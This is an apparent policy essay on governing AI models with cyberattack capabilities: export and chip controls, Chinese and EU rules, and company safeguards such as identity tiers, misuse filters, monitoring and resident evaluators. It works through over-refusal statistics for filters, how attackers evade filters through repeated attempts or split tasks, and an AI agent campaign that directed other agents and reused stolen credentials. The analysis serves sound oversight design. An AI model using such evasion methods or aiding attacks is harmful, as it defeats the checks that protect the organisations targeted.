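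Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, which discusses BIS guidance from May 2026, describes only a decision not to enforce the rule, so the government may never have formally repealed it. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Their conclusion is fair for published weights, but the June order showed that the government will at least try to use older powers to control closed models.

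### State and European law

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois prohibits developers from publishing model weights. Under California's SB 53, letting others copy or modify a frontier model counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights must also publish a report on the model, but the report does not have to show that the model is safe. In 2024 the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics warned that no developer of an open model could take responsibility for what strangers would do with it, and the governor vetoed the bill.

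The EU's AI Act is stricter with the most capable models. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A Chinese company that puts its model on the EU market has the same duties, even if the model is free.

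The EU's code of practice lists cyberattacks among the systemic risks and expects developers to choose safeguards that suit the way they release a model. This standard is hard to meet for open weights, because a filter that users can delete offers little protection. A strict regulator could conclude that publishing certain models in the EU is unlawful, although the AI Act contains no such ban. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which could take down the official download page but could not retrieve private copies. It is too early to know how the Commission will treat a powerful open model.

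### What China is considering

China has the most direct control over the leading open-weight models, because their developers operate under its laws. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped all three releases. An engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that a possible reason is that few people have the computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This argument applies better to rival states than to criminals, who may need to run only one copy.

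Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a simple filing for ordinary models, a security assessment and export controls for frontier ones, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. The researcher Huang Li wants to ban the publication of weights that people could use to find vulnerabilities. If applied literally, this ban would cover every leading open model. In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

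On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. But a developer that made AI technology open source would get an automatic licence, and the catalogue would not cover technology that is already public.

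As written, the draft would probably give officials a record of each release without stopping it. Officials might be able to block a model such as GLM-5.3 by treating it as malicious-code technology, because it can write exploits. But the ministry's public explanation doesn't make clear whether the ban on such technology could cover a general-purpose model. CNAS still sees a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

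The draft also takes the opposite approach to the American order against Anthropic. A Chinese company would not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or website, but would need one to install the model on a customer's computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas. The Chinese test is whether the technology itself leaves the country. This is clearer than the American test, but it would not stop a foreign hacker from using a hosted Chinese model. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the draft appeared.

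### Companies that distribute models

Sites such as Hugging Face offer weights for download and usually cannot track a model after that. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI run open models on their own servers and sell access. They know their customers and could watch for misuse, much as the developer of a closed model does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, says firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act.

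US law does not generally require either type of company to check how well a model can hack before offering it. Congress could require sites to remove models on an official list, but copies multiply quickly. By March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Users could also download the models from sites in China.

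Export law might also apply to American sites that host open-weight models, because goods and software located in the United States are normally subject to its export rules, wherever they were made. If BIS stopped treating certain weights as published, an American site might need a licence to let someone in Brazil download a Chinese model from its servers. An American could still download the same file freely, because that is not an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

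### Businesses that use Chinese models

Private American companies are allowed to use Chinese open-weight models. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Slashdot. Most American restrictions so far apply to the government's own purchases and devices. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and the defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

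In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security centre. The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with companies on this list, but American businesses can still use their models.

An exporter needs a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, which makes it harder for the company to buy American chips but does not stop an American from downloading GLM-5.3. In June, the department postponed adding more than 100 other Chinese firms, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026). Even if the department had listed every Chinese AI developer, their published models would have stayed available.

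The Commerce Department would need a power over imports or use to keep a model out of American businesses. It has one for technology from "foreign adversaries", and used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could forbid American firms to use or host a particular model. But the power rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer would argue that model weights are also informational materials.

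In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in response to alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September, and a warning from Congress followed two months later.

### The House committees' report

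On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees examined where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They found that American firms choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems.

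The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American open-weight initiative;
- set a standard for establishing where a model comes from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
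- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen cannot impose any of this themselves. A contract ban would mostly need a statute or a change to procurement rules, and the Democrats will control the House from January.

The report combines worries that call for different laws, one of which is misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of harm than a benchmark score, though the attack might also have succeeded with another model. None of the restrictions on American contractors would have affected the attacker.

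The committees also worry about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They warn that an altered and renamed model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. They also point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that China may restrict foreign access to its best future models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Huawei, arguing that China gives away the weights to sell the products around them.

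One weakness of the comparison is that a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if China bans the next version. Chinese scholars make the same point by noting that the owners of American closed models can cut off foreigners at any time, as happened with Fable 5 in June. A business that relies on Chinese weights therefore risks losing updates and technical help, which would harm it more slowly than losing the service overnight.

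The committees are also concerned that a Chinese model may harm the company using it, for instance by writing insecure code under certain conditions. Testing would help, and a company with an AI bill of materials would know which models to test.

| Measure | Effect on attackers | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in federal contract work | None | Less use by contractors |
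| AI bill of materials | Almost none | Makes dependence visible |
| Entity List | Can slow a developer's next model | Little, because published models remain available |
| Limits on computing power | Can slow a developer's next model | Gives American rivals time |
| American open models | Depends on what they can do | Gives companies an alternative |

### Computing power

Chip controls are the earliest of the four approaches because they apply before a model is trained. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. If a government denies it those chips, there may be no weights to publish, and officials do not have to recall published weights or persuade a court that publication is not speech.

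The US government first loosened its chip controls in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the bureau's presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to send Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese buyer had to vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

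On 31 May, BIS reminded exporters that they also need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A Chinese laboratory could also still rent chips from a data centre it did not own, for example in Malaysia.

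A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

This design helps BIS avoid the dispute over whether remote use of a model is an export, because a chip is clearly an item it can control. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle that dispute, passed the House 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but has not become law.

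Losing access to overseas chips could greatly delay open-weight releases. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses those chips entirely. Software makers would then have about six more months to use closed models to find and fix flaws before Moonshot's next release. The estimate may be too high, because Moonshot wants to keep its access to the chips.

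Export controls on chips may limit open-weight models less than expected. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, yet DeepSeek published one of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power without stopping DeepSeek. Distillation could also save a laboratory some of the work of building a strong model. China makes its own chips too, although Liang said it takes four from Huawei to match one from Nvidia.

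Chip controls are also imprecise. When a data centre applies for a licence, nobody knows whether its Chinese customer will train a model that finds zero-days or one that translates text. The controls slow both kinds of training and have no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule included a more targeted check. In some cases, cloud providers were expected to ask whether a customer training a model planned to export it, and to apply for a licence if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). This would have done little to limit the spread of open models, because a customer who planned to publish the weights would not have needed an export licence for them.

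### Publishing American models instead

Many American companies and think tanks want the government to support open-weight models at home. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August arguing that open weights make AI more accessible and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the letter opposed a ban, that OpenAI signed it days later, and that the signatories wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying of models. Microsoft sells computing power that customers use to run open models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

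The best argument for this policy is that users will choose Chinese models if American developers stop publishing theirs. Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model and will build on open ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, therefore wants safer American open models to become a national priority. This would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could still use existing Chinese models.

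The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbour, a legal promise that a company will not be liable for certain conduct if it meets set conditions. The leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To claim it, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

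The evaluation standard would determine whether the bargain made zero-day attacks more likely. If models passed only when they gave attackers little beyond what they could already download, American open models might suit customer service and ordinary programming while adding little danger. But that standard would loosen with each new Chinese release. A fixed limit on cyber capability would be safer, even if some programmers then preferred a Chinese model.

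The proposal would also protect developers only from antitrust claims, not from lawsuits over harm, such as one brought by a hospital after criminals used a developer's model to attack it. Congress could offer a safe harbour that limits the liability of developers whose models pass an independent test before publication. This would give developers a reason to test their models, but some victims would have nobody to sue, since the criminals are often abroad. Tech Policy Press suggests a middle course, in which the government allows open models but requires their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

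### One model's path to an American server

GLM-5.3 shows where these measures can and cannot work. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Z.ai released the model on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. US government testers found that it was the best at cyber tasks among the open-weight models they had evaluated, and about four months behind the most advanced American models. A software company in Ohio could download it to search for flaws in its own products, and a criminal in the same city could download it too.

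| Step | Measure that could act | Position for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai trains the model | Entity List; limits on remote use of chips | Z.ai was already on the list; the remote-access rule came three months after the release |
| Z.ai offers it as a hosted service | Chinese law; EU AI Act | China's October draft would not require an export licence; EU duties apply if Z.ai offers it there and it poses systemic risk |
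| Z.ai publishes the weights | Chinese export licence; EU AI Act | The Chinese draft came seven weeks later and would make the licence automatic |
| An American site hosts the file | A duty to remove it | No such duty |
| The Ohio company installs it | A ban on using the model; contract rules | Lawful, unless a government contract forbids it |
| The criminal installs it | The same ban; laws against hacking | Installing it is lawful; attacking someone is a crime |

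A ban on using an open-weight model would probably make a company delete its copy, because the company has lawyers, auditors and customers. A criminal would ignore the ban and could still use the model to find flaws in the company's software, after the company had lost it as a tool for finding them.

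## How companies' own controls could help enforce the rules

Most people use the strongest models on servers controlled by a company, which may already check customers' identities, block some requests and close accounts. Regulators could build on these controls, because a rule is easier to pass and enforce if companies already run the checks it requires. A criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can still ignore the law.

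The June export-control order was about foreigners, but it shut out all of Anthropic's users because the company could not verify their nationality. When a company already has a check in place, officials can inspect it, legislators can see what it costs, and the company has less reason to fight a duty it already meets. OpenAI follows this reasoning in its June blueprint, which treats companies' voluntary commitments, their testing agreements with CAISI and three state laws as a base for federal law.

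Companies' existing checks do not guarantee that a new law will pass. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI called in September for compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reports. The Senate talks still stalled that month, partly over who would run the tests. A company may also support a rule because its own check is cheap, whether or not the check works.

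### Requirements, safe harbours and inspections

The simplest law would require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to use a particular control, such as identity checks for users who want help with exploits. This would stop a careless company from winning customers by dropping the control, but the law may go out of date as attackers change their methods.

A law could instead offer companies a safe harbour from certain lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return nobody could sue it in tort, the law of civil wrongs, when a customer misused its model. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Ball's is narrower because it covers only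 misuse by customers. Few developers would join if courts rarely held them responsible for their customers' crimes, because the safe harbour would add little protection.

Officials could also inspect the records that a company's controls produce. For a filter, they would check whether the logs support the company's claims about it, without having to decide how the filter should work.

American banking law combines all three methods. A bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. It must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them, normally within 30 days. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over these reports and forbids it to warn the customer. Government examiners check the bank's work. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

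Unlike banks, AI companies have no general duty to know their customers, although OpenAI uses the banks' term, "know your customer", for its own checks. A bank can compare a transfer with the customer's income, but an AI company has to judge what a piece of text is for. Criminals also still launder money, so a duty to know customers makes crime harder but doesn't end it.

The controls that AI companies run produce different records:

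| Control | What the company can record | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access tiers | Names, documents, employers, type of access | Whether test applicants with false papers get in |
| Misuse filters | Blocked requests and the reasons | How the filter handles secret test requests |
| Monitoring and bans | Alerts, investigations, closed accounts | How long the company takes to act on an alert |
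| Exclusion by country or owner | Addresses, payment details, ownership papers | Whether excluded firms hold accounts |
| Host and cloud checks | Customers, models they run, computing power they use | Whether the host knows its large customers |
| Defences against distillation | Volume of requests, links between accounts | Whether the company notices a coordinated test |
| Resident evaluators | Findings, and what the company removed from them | The full report |

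### Identity checks and tiered access

Security professionals who verify their identity can get models from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can search a compiled program for flaws without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

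Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), the higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter identity and security checks. The first tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins, and individual researchers can apply. The second, Red Team Access, is available only to organisations, and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, need it. The third is Specialized Access.

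An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today or what they intend. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports misuse that involved stolen customer credentials. In response to this kind of risk, Anthropic is giving Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the long passwords that let a program use a model. Anyone who copies an API key can use the account it belongs to.

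Small organisations may get access through approved partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that build its cyber models into their own security services. A water company with no security staff can benefit, but OpenAI must then rely on the partner to check the water company. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this shifts the risk of poor oversight onto intermediaries. Criminals already abuse the remote-management tools that such service firms use. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, adds that a customer can pass the developer's checks without being ready to use the model safely. For example, an admitted bank still has to decide which employees may use the model on which systems.

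### Misuse filters

A misuse filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores requests or answers for danger and blocks those that score too high. Anthropic says the filters on its generally available models block most cyber work and that it is trying to reduce false alarms for people who write secure code.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes one such interruption. In September, a filter stopped an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 during a coding session, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set one off without typing anything suspicious. This is a particular problem during an attack, when defenders have to show the model the attacker's code. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that restrictive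 models slow defenders while attackers work without such limits.

#### Why most flagged requests are honest

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms if malicious requests are rare. Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- malicious requests flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
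- honest requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- share of flagged requests that are malicious: 990 ÷ 10,980 = 9%

The controls let only 10 malicious requests through, but they block 10 honest requests for every malicious one they block. A company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban honest people, and a law requiring it to report every flag would mostly give the government honest people's names.

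Vetting can reduce these false alarms. Suppose that vetted professionals send 800,000 of the requests and the company switches off the filter for them. The result depends on how many malicious requests come from vetted accounts:

| | No vetting | 20 malicious requests from vetted accounts | 200 malicious requests from vetted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests blocked | 9,990 | 1,990 | 1,992 |
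| Malicious requests that get through | 10 | 30 | 208 |
| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | 9% | 33% | 28% |

In the middle column, vetting prevents 8,000 honest requests from being blocked but lets through 20 more malicious ones. In the last column, attackers have stolen or bought more vetted accounts, and about 20 times as many malicious requests succeed as with no vetting. The benefit of tiered access therefore depends heavily on account security. The figures are invented, and Anthropic reduces its filters for vetted users instead of removing them all, but any real programme also has to risk letting through more malicious requests in order to block fewer honest ones.

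#### Testing a filter

A regulator could test a filter with requests that the company has not seen. If the filter stops all 300 malicious test requests, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. But real attackers may write different requests. In June, Amazon's researchers reported a new way around Fable 5's safeguards that a test made up of old methods would not have found.

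Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one request through. In practice, a trick that works once will probably work again, so the company has to notice the failed attempts and close the account before one succeeds.

#### Anthropic's pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei also announced a delay in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gave the delay more prominence, but the pause on release matters more for zero-days because it affects who can use a model that already exists.

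A legislature could turn this into a rule that forbids general release until a model's filter passes a government test. The rule would need to limit both missed attacks and false alarms, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking every request. Reducing the false-alarm rate in the example from 1% to 0.1% would cut blocked legitimate requests from 9,990 to 999, and about half of the flagged requests would then be malicious. Under its voluntary pause, Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough, and it loses sales while it waits.

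### Monitoring and account bans

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, so monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

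Monitoring requires stored conversations, but many businesses pay for "zero data retention", under which the AI company deletes their data after answering. OpenAI warns that it may limit these customers' access to its more permissive cyber models. In November, Anthropic opened a public test of a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems search the conversations for signs of misuse and create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team when they find any. The case contains no prompts or answers, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations.

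Sending alerts to the customer works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password, or whose AI agent has started breaking into databases. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the alert goes to the attacker's own team. It also makes inspection harder, because a regulator could count the alerts at Anthropic but would have to ask the customer for the evidence.

A company that finds misuse can close the account, but the user may open another or buy access from an illegal reseller. Attackers also learn from a ban that the company has noticed them. Banks have to avoid giving customers this kind of warning when they report them. An AI law could let officials ask for a short delay before a ban so that they can trace the people behind the account, though the delay would give the attackers more time with the model.

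Regulators could measure how quickly companies act on alerts and how often banned users return. The number of bans alone would be a poor measure of a company's controls, because a company with many bans may have good monitoring or unusually many criminals among its customers.

### Exclusion by country or owner

Anthropic refuses companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer its models. It can check registration papers and payment details, but a buyer can hide the real owner behind a shell company. A Singaporean firm could also pass the test even if a Chinese laboratory owned 40% of it and had great influence over it. By comparison, American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account.

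Excluding customers by owner is still more practical than excluding them by nationality, because a company has ownership papers and a developer has far fewer business customers than individual users. A legal duty to exclude by owner would also help the developers that already do so, since an excluded firm could not move to a less careful American competitor. The duty would do little to stop criminals, who can be based anywhere.

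### Model hosts and cloud providers

In its October proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, inference providers (the services that host and run AI models), companies that build products on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. In the announcement of 21 October, OpenAI argues that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

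Many inference providers run open-weight models, but a duty to secure their systems may not require them to screen customers. A host could protect its servers perfectly and still sell an attacker as much access to a model as they could pay for. A law aimed at zero-days would have to state that hosts must check who their customers are or watch for misuse.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon and Google operate Anthropic's new monitoring system themselves. They could in principle run similar checks on hosted copies of GLM or Kimi. OpenAI would benefit commercially from a duty to run such checks, because it would raise the cost of running competing models, but that alone is not a reason to reject the idea.

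A company that runs a model for its customers receives every request they send, but one that rents out bare machines may know only the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. Reporting large training runs would also not reveal an attacker who only wants to run a finished model, which takes much less computing power.

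The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, emphasises ordinary security practices. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) point out that long-standing good practices already address the kind of break-ins AI systems have carried out. These practices protect against every attacker, whichever model they use and whoever hosts it.

### Defences against distillation

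A developer can limit the number of questions an account asks, look for accounts that work together, and withhold the model's detailed reasoning, which is valuable for training another model. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a 30 September post announcing that the company had disrupted a coordinated campaign of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026), Anthropic's September threat report also covered illicit distillation.

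Limits on single accounts are easy to evade. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A company can detect such accounts only if it links them, for example through shared payment details or similar questions.

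Several developers may each see only a small part of the same campaign, so they would do better to share what they find. When they accuse a foreign laboratory, outsiders mostly have to take their word for it, and American developers benefit when the US government restricts Chinese competitors. If a regulator could inspect the logs, a decision to punish the laboratory would rest on stronger evidence.

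### Resident evaluators

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for months can see more than a visitor could. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that all AI companies admit them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff from the research organisation METR now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has since made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

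METR's first months at Anthropic show the value and limits of this arrangement. In November, METR publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers couldn't check METR's conclusion.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners are government employees with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them. Amodei's proposals for legislation would put resident evaluators into law. For models that find zero-days, a useful law would let evaluators test filters on real traffic and read the records of bans, and would give a regulator the unredacted report.

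### Objections and replies

#### Companies would mark their own work

A company chooses what to log and which failures to publish. If the law relied on those figures, the company could meet its duty by measuring something easy. Secret test requests, sampled records and resident evaluators reduce this problem. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on frontier development can be independently audited. But the company being audited may pay the auditor, as companies would pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

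The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using assessors that do not depend on developers' money, such as the US government-funded research centres MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It also proposes them as a check on the NSA, which helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and staff who know the field.

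#### Large companies would gain

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls Amodei's plan to slow the frontier a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from competitors. Controls can have the same effect. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 10% at one earning $100 million.

Exempting small companies from vetting users would work only if their models were weak, because attackers can misuse a capable model whatever the size of its developer. It would be better for developers to share the cost of vetting. An independent body could vet security professionals once and issue a certificate that every developer accepts, so honest researchers would not have to prove their identity to each company separately. But a criminal who fooled the body could use every developer's models, so developers would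 still need their own monitoring.

#### Users would lose privacy

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Data retention is compulsory for all participants. The logs are themselves a security risk because they may describe unfixed flaws. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* warns that a thief who got into OpenAI's logs would find unpatched vulnerabilities at many organisations.

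Storing the data with each customer, as Anthropic's new system does, avoids putting all of it in one place. A law could also set a deadline for deleting logs and let regulators see statistics by default, but require a court order for the content. American law on such access is unsettled. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional protection for records held by their bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Conversations with an AI model can reveal at least as much about a person as their movements do, so a statute should not rely on *Miller*.

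#### Companies might break antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and that ban could cover an agreement to delay models. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. According to Trent, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. Companies may lawfully reach the same view separately, so the subscribers will have to show that the leaders made an agreement.

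The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Exchanging the technical signs of an attack is fairly safe, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts it from antitrust law while the act remains in force. Agreeing on release dates is much riskier. Ball suggests that companies share safety information through a third party. OpenAI asked for legal certainty for safety cooperation in its June blueprint, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

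A law requiring every developer to run the same controls would remove much of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

#### Downloaded models escape the checks

None of these controls applies to a model that someone runs privately, so strict rules for closed models may push attackers towards open ones. The controls are still worth keeping if open models are weaker, because attackers who have to use a weaker model will find fewer flaws. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, the gap AISI found in July, controls on a new closed model can keep its abilities from most attackers for about that long, unless someone steals the weights.
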